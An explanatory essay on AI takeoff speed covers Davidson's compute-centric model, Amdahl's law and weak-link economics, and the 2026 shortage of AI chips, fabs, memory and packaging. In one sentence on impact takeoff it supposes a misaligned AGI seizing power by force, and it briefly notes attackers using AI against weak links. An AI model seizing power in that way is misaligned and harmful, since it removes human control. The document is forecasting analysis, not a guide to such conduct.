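# What could slow an AI takeoff: chip fabrication, training data, deployment and the movement of labour

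## Takeoff speed and the delays its models leave out

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing nearly all of it. Researchers' guesses about how long it would last range from days to decades. Part of the disagreement is about AI itself, but a good deal of it is about the industries, organisations and workers around it. Models of takeoff often leave out delays that could each last years: chip factories, training data and new research ideas may not keep up with AI's progress, organisations may not use AI as soon as it is good enough, and workers whose tasks disappear may not move straight on to other tasks.

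A common starting point for estimating takeoff speed is *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) by Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson defines takeoff as the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* instead measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, a later period that Davidson thinks would probably last less than a year. Davidson uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can readily perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether as one system or as many working together.

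A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or the mental part of work done on site, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, so 20% of tasks means 20% of that pay. He concedes that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point, but a few one-off successes such as self-driving cars could account for 5%, and by 50% the transformation might be well under way. AI at the starting point could add roughly $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion.

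AI can readily perform a task if organisations would profit from the engineering and workflow changes the task requires, and could finish those changes within a year if they made them a priority. An AI that could handle insurance claims only after an insurer had spent five years rebuilding its records could not readily perform that task. *Automating* a task also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does it now. Both conditions can be met before anyone puts the AI to work.

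Davidson's measure tracks what he calls capabilities takeoff, the growth of AI's abilities. His full *Takeoff speeds report* describes how impact takeoff, the growth of AI's effects on the world, could be slower or faster than this. Regulation and caution could make it slower by keeping very capable AI out of most of the economy for decades. It would be faster if organisations adopted strong AI with much less delay than weak AI, or, in the extreme case, if regulation held AI's economic effects near zero until a misaligned AGI took power by force. Davidson considers impact takeoff more important and harder to forecast. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guessed that capabilities would take about 3 years to go from 20% to 100%, but that actual use would take about 10 years to go from 20% to over 95% of economic tasks, provided that AI is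 aligned with human intentions.

A fast takeoff leaves people little time to act between the first clear evidence of danger and the point when it is too late. It also gives safety researchers less time to study systems that resemble dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous themselves. Rivals have less time to catch up with the leading developer, which makes it more likely that one company or country gains a decisive advantage.

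### Davidson's compute-centric model

The model extends Biological Anchors, a forecasting framework that Ajeya Cotra developed in 2020. Both start from the assumption that some amount of computing power, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. Davidson's median for that amount is 10^36 FLOP, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Better algorithms then do only one thing in the model: they stretch each FLOP further. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this efficiency, and for the largest training run it comes to

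effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Since the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. The length of takeoff is roughly how much more effective compute AGI needs than 20%-AI, divided by how fast the largest training run grows.

There is little evidence on how much more training compute AI would need to go from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them, as Davidson acknowledges. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which makes about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Human brain sizes suggest a smaller gap. Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about 5 extra IQ points. If that pattern held far beyond the human range, which is a big stretch, a brain ten times larger would gain 120 points, and Davidson reckons one or two orders of magnitude more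 compute would then close the gap. But this treats intelligence as a single scale. Compared with people, AI is far better at some tasks than at others, so a limited system could automate the first fifth of tasks long before any system can do the last fifth. Davidson settled on four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, and thought anything from one to eight plausible.

To estimate the speed, he first assumed that AI does not help with research. Investors "wake up" to AI's potential once it can automate about 6% of tasks, and they invest heavily in chips, chip design and algorithms. The largest training run then grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, slowing to 0.4 when developers can no longer raise their share of the world's chips. At an average of 0.5 a year, growth of four orders of magnitude takes 8 years. A more careful simulation, with some extra bottlenecks, gave about 12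 years.

Davidson then included AI's contribution to its own development. Better software means more effective compute in the largest training run, so the next AI can do more tasks, including software research. It also lets the same chips run more copies of that AI. Chip design has the same two feedback loops, and so does the wider economy, because a richer world buys more chips. In the simplest version of the model, AI's contribution to the growth of research input is the fraction of tasks it does multiplied by the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows at 100% a year and human research effort at 25%, AI becomes the bigger source of growth once it does a quarter of the tasks. Davidson thought the threshold was more realistically nearer 35%, after allowing for the tasks that AI still cannot do. With the feedback loops included, his best-guess takeoff time fell from 12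 years to about 5.

Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* highlights an example of where these loops lead. It assumes that 20,000 good researchers now double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. It also assumes that the work gets 100 times harder by the time AGI arrives, so a doubling takes 4 million researcher-years. A developer that trained AGI with 10^32 FLOP over four months could then run about 100 million AI researchers on a tenth of the same computing power. Simple division gives a doubling in two weeks, though Davidson puts it at about a month. But 100 million researchers don't solve a problem 100 million times faster than one, and they may have to wait for experiments to run. The full model has parameters for both effects. Alexander tried different values and found that extreme settings of either could remove the explosive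 growth, though he doubted that such settings matched anything in real economies.

Davidson ran the simulation 10,000 times with parameters drawn at random from ranges he thought plausible. The table gives the length of takeoff in years, assuming full automation comes by 2100. The last column gives his own estimate, adjusted for what he knew the model left out.

| Percentile | Simulation, whole economy | Simulation, AI software and hardware research | Davidson's own view, whole economy |
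|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 |

The median of 2.9 years is shorter than the best guess of 5 for two reasons. Davidson discarded draws which implied that AI in 2023 could already automate more than 1% of the economy, and this cut the typical gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. Some draws also make AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so the research is already advancing quickly when the measured takeoff begins.

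None of this requires a sudden jump in ability. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued in 2018 that a slightly worse AI would come before any world-changing one, and so takeoff would be slow, meaning that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in one year. Davidson agrees that a slightly worse AI would come first, but argues that progress can be continuous and still very fast. His simulations met Christiano's test for a slow takeoff 74% of the time.

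These results are from 2023, and the dates that went with them now look too late. The simulations put the median arrival of full automation in 2043. Alexander already thought in June 2023 that the model's wake-up date, around 2034, was much too late. In his 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he judged that Cotra's framework had impressively good premises but a conclusion "twenty years too late". This also matters for takeoff speed, because Davidson's takeoff results are most sensitive to the compute needed for AGI. When he lowered the median for that parameter to 10^31 FLOP, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years and the 90th percentile to 6.1. If AGI is turning out easier to reach than he assumed, his model implies a faster takeoff than its headline figure.

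### What the model leaves out

Davidson listed the omissions himself, with the direction in which he thought each would push. They do not all point the same way.

The model has no lag between developing AI and deploying it. Adding one would delay the help that early systems give to research and chip production, so AGI would arrive later and takeoff would be slower. Davidson expected this effect to be modest, because AI research and chip-making are not customer-facing and so meet less regulation and distrust. A lag could also make takeoff shorter when measured by actual use. If organisations take longer to adopt weak AI than strong AI, the start of takeoff is delayed more than its end. The one-year limit in the definition of "readily" already captures some of this. Reorganising a job so that AI can do a fifth of it is slow and awkward, so an AI that can take over that fifth within a year must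 already be quite capable, and may not be far from being able to do the whole job.

In the model, people whose tasks are taken over by AI move instantly to the tasks that remain, including those in AI research. In reality, fewer of them would be improving AI than in the model, which would delay AGI. The length of the delay depends on whether AI takes over whole jobs or parts of jobs. A programmer who hands half the work to AI can carry on with the other half immediately, whereas someone whose entire occupation has been automated has to find and learn another.

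The model's inputs don't include data or training environments, the real or simulated settings in which AI learns by trial and error. Takeoff would be slower than the model predicts if good data and environments take a long time to produce, and faster if developers can expand them quickly. Rising investment and automation could increase the supply of data much as they increase the supply of compute, but the stock of high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years, as compute was.

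The last and most fundamental assumption is that AGI will come from improving and enlarging existing methods, without a new algorithmic paradigm, meaning a basically different way of building AI. If the field does need one, extra compute may help little until somebody finds it, and Davidson counts this among the best arguments for a slow takeoff. But a new paradigm could also work so much better that AI crosses most of the gap at once. He roughly estimated a 6% chance of a jump near human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress. He started with a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which found large jumps in about half of 38 technological trends. He divided that share by four because the surveyors had gone looking for jumps, divided by four again because general intelligence is so broad, and then doubled the result to allow for an argument based on the leap between chimpanzees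 and humans.

Davidson lengthened his takeoff forecast by about 30% in general to account for lags in deploying AI within AI research, the movement of workers, and unglamorous work such as gathering data. He also added about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff under one year, mostly to allow for sudden jumps. The two changes nearly cancel at the median, but they widen the range at both ends. He made the adjustments by eye rather than with a simulation. The 30% accounts for ordinary testing and gradual release, but not for any deliberate decision to slow down because of catastrophic risk.

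Later models have filled in some of the gaps. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts a series of milestones, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. Until the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), it left out the time developers need to retrain a model before they benefit from a new algorithm. Including that time made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The model still doesn't treat data as a separate input, and implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland, a co-author, guesses that modelling data properly would push the milestones back a bit. The model also leaves out automated chip research, and one of his co-authors thinks that including it would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. Adding detail also has drawbacks. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI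 R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. Its author objects that changing just one of the 33 could move the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

By mid-2026, AI had begun to speed up AI research. In an internal survey that April, staff at the AI developer Anthropic estimated on average that AI made their coding four times as fast, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* treats such self-reports as probably too high. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its authors, estimated the true speed-up at AGI companies to be about twofold. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research on tasks with checkable answers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running.

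## How one slow step limits a fast process

Suppose a project takes ten months, and AI makes nine months of the work instantaneous. The project still takes a month. It has become ten times as fast, and no further improvement in AI's part of the work can make it any faster. Much of the gain also comes early: if AI did its nine months of work only ten times as fast as people, the project would already be down to 1.9 months. This is Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 argument by the computer architect Gene Amdahl about why extra processors speed up a program only so far. If a share p of the original time goes s times as fast, then

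speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

and however large s becomes, the speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − p).

The law holds only if nothing shortens the last month. Sometimes nothing can, as when a medical trial has to follow its patients for a month. But often the people whose work AI has taken over can help with the work that remains. Extra AI work can also replace some of it, as when an engineer runs a thousand simulations to avoid one physical test. How much this helps depends on how easily one kind of work can substitute for another.

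### What partial automation can add

Economists represent this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Davidson uses one for GDP and another of the same form for research. With N equally important tasks, the simplest version is

Y = [(y₁^ρ + y₂^ρ + … + y_N^ρ) / N]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is total output, such as a year's GDP or a year's research progress, and y₁ is the amount of work done on task 1. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how well extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. At ρ = 1, Y is the plain average of the y's, so it doesn't matter which task gets extra work. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, Y approaches the smallest of the y's, and extra work on any other task adds almost nothing.

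Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. When one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers increase their use of it relative to the other by σ%. The formula is called "constant elasticity of substitution", or CES, because σ stays the same whatever the mix of tasks. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and every task is essential.

Before AI, suppose that people put one unit of work into each task, so Y = 1. AI then takes over a share x of the tasks. People concentrate on the rest, and each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) units of work. AI has to supply at least as much on each of its own tasks, or people would still be doing some of them. So output is at least

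1/(1 − x)

For the upper bound, let the amount of AI work grow without limit. Since ρ is negative, y^ρ shrinks to zero for the automated tasks and they drop out of the sum. The human tasks that remain give

[(1 − x) × (1/(1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

The exponent, 1 − 1/ρ, equals 1/(1 − σ). Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes σ two thirds and the exponent 3. He based that guess on evidence he calls only weakly relevant, and the choice of ρ matters a great deal, as the last column shows.

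| Share of tasks automated | Output rises at least | At most, if ρ = −0.5 (σ ≈ 0.67) | At most, if σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times | 2.7 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times | 7.2 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 8,000 times | 72 times |

Automating the last few tasks raises the cap on output the most. With σ at 0.3, going from 95% to 99% automation raises the cap from 72 to about 720. At 100% there is no cap, and output grows in proportion to the number of AIs.

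That holds only if labour is the sole input. In Davidson's full model, machines and equipment do a fixed fraction of the tasks, and neither people nor AIs can take their place. Building a house, for example, takes physical inputs as well as thought. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would multiply GDP by about 6 and progress in hardware research by about 100. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* puts the GDP figure at about 4, the value the formula gives if equipment earns half of all income and ρ is −0.5. Near such a cap, going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might not come close to doubling GDP.

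The cap rises as equipment accumulates and technology improves. Davidson thinks it rises unrealistically slowly in his own model, because the model leaves out AI's contribution to research outside software and chips. He would expect billions of AGIs to design robot factories that can collectively copy themselves within a year, and to do so well before equipment grows that fast in the model.

### Weak links in the wider economy

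Performing a string quartet takes four musicians as long as it did two centuries ago. But their pay has to keep up with pay in jobs where productivity has risen, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. William Baumol described this in the 1960s, and economists now use the term "Baumol effects" wherever spending shifts towards things that improve slowly. If AI makes some tasks very cheap, their share of GDP falls and the share taken up by tasks AI can't do keeps growing.

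This has already happened to computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows that the share of US business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Prices fell faster than use grew, as the formula predicts when σ is below 1.

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call tasks in such an economy "weak links" because the scarcest one limits the whole chain. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He adds that weak links may limit the benefits of AI without limiting the harm. An attacker who uses AI to break into the financial system or a virology lab has to damage only one link.

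Jones and Tonetti calculate how much richer the economy would be if some tasks became infinitely productive overnight. Software is about 2% of GDP, and with σ at 0.5, infinite software would make the economy only about 2% richer. For cognitive work worth a third of GDP, with σ at 0.3, the gain is 18%. These gains are so small partly because the calculation holds work on all other tasks fixed. In the simple version above, automating a third of the tasks adds at least 50%, because the people who did them move to the remaining tasks.

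Their choice of 0.3 for σ is based on studies of how easily machinery replaces labour, which mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7. The true σ should be lower than these estimates, because the studies also count cases where firms switch whole tasks from people to machines. But all this evidence comes from modest changes in the past. *Comment on Barnett 2025*, a critique of one forecast of AI's effect on growth, warns against applying such estimates to a thousandfold increase in the remote workforce. If tasks differ slightly more than the formula allows, σ can start high and then fall quickly, so past data could miss a severe bottleneck.

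Jones and Tonetti also measured past automation by having ChatGPT list 100 or more tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in various years. Across US private business, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and machines' productivity rose at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If automation had stopped in 1950, with machines still improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of later productivity growth would have been lost. Better machines were therefore of little use without new tasks to apply them to. The measurement is fragile, though, because if the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum productivity gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

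They then simulated the future with a model in which new ideas improve machines, and better machines help to produce both goods and ideas. If automation continues as it has in private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. (The figure was 19% in an earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti.) For the next 75 years, the results are almost the same whether people eventually hand over every task or 3% of tasks stay human forever. After that, growth explodes if every task is handed over, but sinks towards 0.5% a year if 3% stay human, because the model assumes people get better at tasks at that rate.

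In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti regard this as an extreme case and find it striking that the explosion still takes about 40 years.

### Whether automation can outrun the cap

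*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. But the cap they impose depends on the share of tasks that AI cannot do, and that share can shrink. If it shrinks by 1% a year, the cap rises by 1/(1 − σ) percent a year, or about 1.4% with σ at 0.3. At the historical rate for private business, 1.7%, the cap rises by 2.4% a year, and at the computer industry's 4.2% it rises by 6%. If AI took over half of the remaining tasks every year, the cap would multiply by 2.7 each year, and weak links would hardly restrain growth. So even with a very low σ, the forecast depends mainly on how fast AI takes over new tasks.

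Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes this objection to Jones and Tonetti, whose examples of tasks that may stay human for decades include caring for a confused dementia patient at night and rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any such tasks that growth requires, and expects annual growth of at least 30% by 2040. The fastest scenario in the draft he discusses, which sets σ at 0.2, reaches 13%. He argues that once human labour is no longer the weak link, σ stops mattering in the way Jones and Tonetti suppose, and energy or something similar becomes the limit. He is right that their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. But his forecast depends on human-level robots arriving around 2030, a date he reaches by extending trends in cognitive tasks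 to physical ones.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. Better AI can help by doing a larger share of the research tasks, or by getting more work out of each chip on the tasks it already does. If only the share grows, AI spreads the same chips over more and more tasks, while if only the efficiency grows, research runs into a cap set by the tasks that still need people. Although AI never takes over the last task in this model, progress can accelerate without end if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the cap and the amount of AI labour.

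Tadepalli estimates from recent trends that doubling effort yields about 3.45 doublings of the cap but only 1.07 doublings of AI labour. These estimates are very uncertain, and 49% of his simulations lead to runaway progress. Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations, so tasks that only people can do are probably not the main obstacle within AI research. His model deliberately leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, which could be the scarcer input.

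*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem as a loop of steps whose effects multiply. Suppose 1% better algorithms make AI 1% more capable, but 1% more capable AI finds new improvements only 0.2% faster. Multiplying the two steps gives the loop a strength of 0.2, so one weak step weakens the whole loop. Progress accelerates by itself only if 1% better algorithms raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, through all routes combined. By a rough calculation, this would require each one-point rise in a standard index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents, and think it has been rising.

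### Ceilings, speed limits and waiting times

People use "bottleneck" for delays that affect a takeoff in different ways. If nothing held it back, a quantity that grew tenfold a year would take four years to grow 10,000-fold, which is how much effective compute has to grow in Davidson's central estimate.

A ceiling at 1,000 times the starting level would have no effect for three years, then stop growth until the scarce input became more plentiful. Equipment limits GDP in this way in Davidson's model, so AI's economic impact could take off very fast and then stall. A limit on the growth rate, by contrast, would slow growth from the start. If the quantity could only triple each year, it would take more than eight years to grow 10,000-fold.

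The *Takeoff speeds report* points out that in standard growth models, doubling all the inputs to production doubles GDP immediately, but doubling the inputs to research only doubles the rate at which technology improves. The improvements then take years to add up to a doubling of GDP. So if AI can't do some of the research, the limited amount that people can do caps each year's research, which slows technology's improvement without capping the level it can eventually reach.

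The effect of a waiting time depends on where it falls. A single one-year wait between the start and the end of the takeoff lengthens it from four years to five. If the wait delays the start and the end equally, the takeoff comes a year later but still lasts four years. If every tenfold step has to wait a year, the takeoff lasts eight years.

Waits matter most in feedback loops, where they recur in every cycle. Developers can run better software on all their existing chips straight away, but a better chip design is no use until a factory has made the chips, sometimes with new manufacturing equipment. If each generation of chips has to be in use before AI can design the next, and each takes a year to make, there can be at most one generation a year, even if AI finishes the design in an afternoon.

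## Why making more AI chips takes years

A better chip design adds to the world's computing power sooner if the factories to make it already exist. When those factories have room, an order for AI processors takes some months to fill. Otherwise, a chipmaker has to put up a building, fill it with machines and learn to run them well, which takes four or five years. In 2026 the existing factories could not keep up with demand for AI chips, and much of the industry was waiting for new ones.

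The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI processors, which Nvidia, Google and others design. TSMC depends on other companies for machines, memory chips and materials, and a shortage of any of these can delay the finished product.

### From blank wafer to finished processor

A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits on silicon wafers, thin discs 300 millimetres across. The work happens in a cleanroom, where a cubic foot of air may hold no more than 10 to 100 particles of half a micron or larger, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. A leading-edge fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion, most of it spent on hundreds or thousands of specialised machines. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a fab takes two to three years to build. Cleanroom space was already scarce, and TSMC was speeding up construction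 and planning to wind down two old fabs partly to reuse their space.

Each wafer goes through the same cycle many times. One machine lays down a thin film and another coats it with a light-sensitive layer. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the film, clean the wafer and polish it flat. A modern processor has dozens of patterned layers, and the full process has thousands of steps and takes months. Doubling the number of machines in a fab can double the number of wafers it makes, but it doesn't shorten the time each wafer takes.

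The finest layers of a chip need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which a lithography machine makes by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines. One weighs about 180 tons and takes four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation in the fab. The latest standard model exposes up to 230 wafers an hour. If each wafer needed 20 EUV exposures, one machine running nonstop could handle about 8,300 wafers a month.

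In July ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 for 2026, compared with the 44 it shipped in 2025. It plans to add 30% for 2027, bringing the total to about 85, and is looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. Demand has already raised these plans slightly since April, when the company was aiming for at least 60 in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027 (MarketBeat, *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Faster expansion is difficult because ASML's specialised suppliers have to expand too, and because grinding the optics and testing the finished machines are slow.

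Even if ASML raises its output of EUV machines by 30% a year, the number in use grows more slowly, because each year's deliveries add to a fleet of older machines that stay in use for a long time. Suppose chipmakers had 300 machines at the start of 2026, a round number for illustration. Deliveries of 65, 85 and 110 over the next three years would then enlarge the fleet by 22%, 23% and 24%.

Some of the chips on a finished wafer don't work. The share that do is the yield. In the simplest model it depends on the number of fatal defects per square centimetre, D, and the area of the chip, A:

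yield = e^(−D × A)

A large AI processor covers about 8 square centimetres, close to the biggest area that a lithography machine can print at once. If any defect ruined a chip, only 20% of these processors would work at 0.2 defects per square centimetre. Halving the defects would raise that to 45%, more than doubling the fab's output of working chips. Real yields are higher because designers include spare circuits and can still sell many chips that have a defect. Engineers reduce defects by repeatedly running wafers, tracing the faults and adjusting the settings, but a change at one step can cause a fault hundreds of steps later. Wei estimates that a new fab takes one to two years after construction to reach high output.

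An AI processor also needs fast memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of eight, twelve or more ordinary memory (DRAM) chips, joined by thousands of vertical connections. Each layer adds a chance of failure. If each of 12 layers had a 99% chance of bonding properly, about 11% of stacks would fail. HBM also takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, and the ratio could approach four in the next generation, according to figures from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). A memory maker that switches wafers to HBM therefore gives up about three units of ordinary memory for each unit of HBM it gains.

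Memory of both kinds was scarce and expensive in 2026. Wei joked in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that he was jealous of a memory company's gross margin of 86%, when TSMC's own was about 68%. Memory makers are expanding fast, and ASML (2026) expected its revenue from them to grow by about 75% over the year. But they need cleanrooms and EUV machines as well, so they are in the same queue as TSMC. HBM even takes up some of TSMC's own capacity, because the bottom chip of a stack can come from its 3-nanometre production lines. ("3-nanometre" is the name of a generation of manufacturing technology, and doesn't describe the size of any particular feature.)

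Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, both sit on an interposer, a piece of silicon with very fine wiring. The interposer sits on a base that connects to the circuit board. Nvidia's Blackwell combines two large processor chips with eight HBM stacks in one package. Wei said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed competing packaging technology, since customers who can package chips elsewhere will buy more wafers from TSMC.

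Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. Packaging can expand this quickly partly because it doesn't need EUV machines, but it still needs other equipment and parts. The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries has agreed to make interposers, one of those parts, for TSMC under a five-year, $2 billion contract, but its production will ramp up only in the first half of 2028.

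Testing comes last, and it has become slower. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, Hopper, and the next generation, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long. If each package takes four times as long to test, a chipmaker needs four times as many testing machines to keep output level.

### Upgrading a fab or building one

A chipmaker can add wafer capacity by putting new machines into an existing fab or building a new one. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade takes about two years and a new leading-edge fab takes four to five. The table combines Epoch's estimates with Wei's figures for construction and ramp-up.

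| Stage | Upgrading an existing fab | Building a new leading-edge fab |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and permits | Little, because the site is already running | Varies, up to several years |
| Building and cleanroom | Already there | 2 to 3 years |
| Delivery of lithography machines | 12 to 18 months | 12 to 18 months, largely during construction |
| Installation and ramp-up | 6 to 12 months | 1 to 2 years |
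| Total | About 2 years | 4 to 5 years |

Permits are the least predictable part of building a fab. Federal environmental reviews in the United States took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. Epoch AI expects them to matter less in the current political climate, and a company can apply for permits before it has funding. Construction took about two and a half years for American fabs between 2010 and 2020.

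These figures apply to manufacturing processes that already work. Wei estimated that developing A14, the successor to TSMC's 2-nanometre process, building the capacity for it and reaching high-volume production would take five to seven years in total. TSMC plans to start volume production in 2028. A14 chips should run 10 to 15% faster than 2-nanometre ones at the same power, and fit close to 20% more circuitry in the same area. New processes therefore add computing power slowly, and each brings a fairly modest gain.

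TSMC is expanding its 3-nanometre output by converting machines from its 5-nanometre lines in Tainan. It is also adding three fabs, although it doesn't normally expand a process that has reached its planned capacity. The new fab in Tainan should start volume production in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the second half, and one in Japan in 2028. The Arizona building was already complete in April 2026, more than a year before volume production there is due to start.

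Davidson's median estimate is that takeoff lasts three years. If a chipmaker began a two-year upgrade at the start, the extra chips would arrive before the takeoff ended, but a new fab, which takes five years, would reach full output only after the takeoff was over. A takeoff that short would have to run mostly on chips from fabs that companies had decided to build before it began.

### The shortage of 2026

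TSMC spent $101 billion on buildings and equipment in the three years to 2025. It first budgeted $52 billion to $56 billion for 2026 alone, then raised this in July to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company kept to that budget in October. But spending the money also takes time. TSMC had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach its budget, it would have to spend at least $19 billion in the last quarter, up from less than $14 billion in the third.

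TSMC's need for machines grew even faster than its budget. By July it expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated, and Cliff Hou, a senior executive, said the company had never seen demand change so much or so often. Chipmaking tools that used to arrive in three to six months now reportedly take up to eight. EUV machines take even longer. Tom's Hardware also reports that TSMC, which normally bargains hard with its suppliers, placed this year's orders at existing prices, apparently because it now cares more about getting the machines on time than about getting a lower price.

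In the short run, AI chips can take capacity from other products. SemiAnalysis puts AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre output at just under 60% in 2026 and projects 86% for 2027. Weak smartphone sales, partly the result of expensive memory, help free up capacity. If TSMC reassigned a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers that now go to smartphones, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. But capacity can be reassigned only once. Raising AI's share from 60% to 86% of the same output gives it about 43% more wafers, and taking the remaining 14% would add only another 16%. After that, AI's supply of these wafers can grow no faster than TSMC's total output of them.

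The next source of supply is the 2-nanometre process, which entered volume production at the end of 2025. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) puts its capacity at about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, though it notes estimates as high as 140,000. AI chips won't get all of this capacity, because smartphone makers want it too.

The shortage is likely to last. SemiAnalysis expects TSMC to fall short of demand for at least two more years. In October ASML reported that its biggest customers expected demand for their own products to exceed supply through at least 2028, and that some were already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). Shortages also affect less prominent parts of the industry, including lasers and printed circuit boards, according to a product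 director at the chip designer Broadcom (Jacobs, *Broadcom sounds the alarm*, 2026).

TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. But TSMC arranges its machines with suppliers well in advance, so its plans already reflect what those suppliers can deliver, and TSMC can carry them out smoothly and still make too few chips. ASML now expects its planned output for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of its customers' demand.

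### Why chipmakers build less than their customers ask for

Despite these high profits, chipmakers don't build as much as they can, partly because they don't believe the total demand their customers forecast. Wei said he thinks each customer gives him an honest forecast, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If three AI developers each expect to win half the market and order chips accordingly, their orders add up to one and a half times the market. So TSMC makes its own, lower estimate. It also checks its customers' progress on data centres, from the buildings down to the racks, to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

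Building too many fabs would also cost TSMC more than building too few. If it builds too few, it loses some sales, though some of those customers will wait. But it has to pay for every fab it builds, even one that stands partly idle. A $20 billion fab whose cost is spread over five years adds $4 billion a year to expenses whether or not anyone orders chips. Wei has warned that careless investment would be a disaster for the company, as Tom's Hardware reported.

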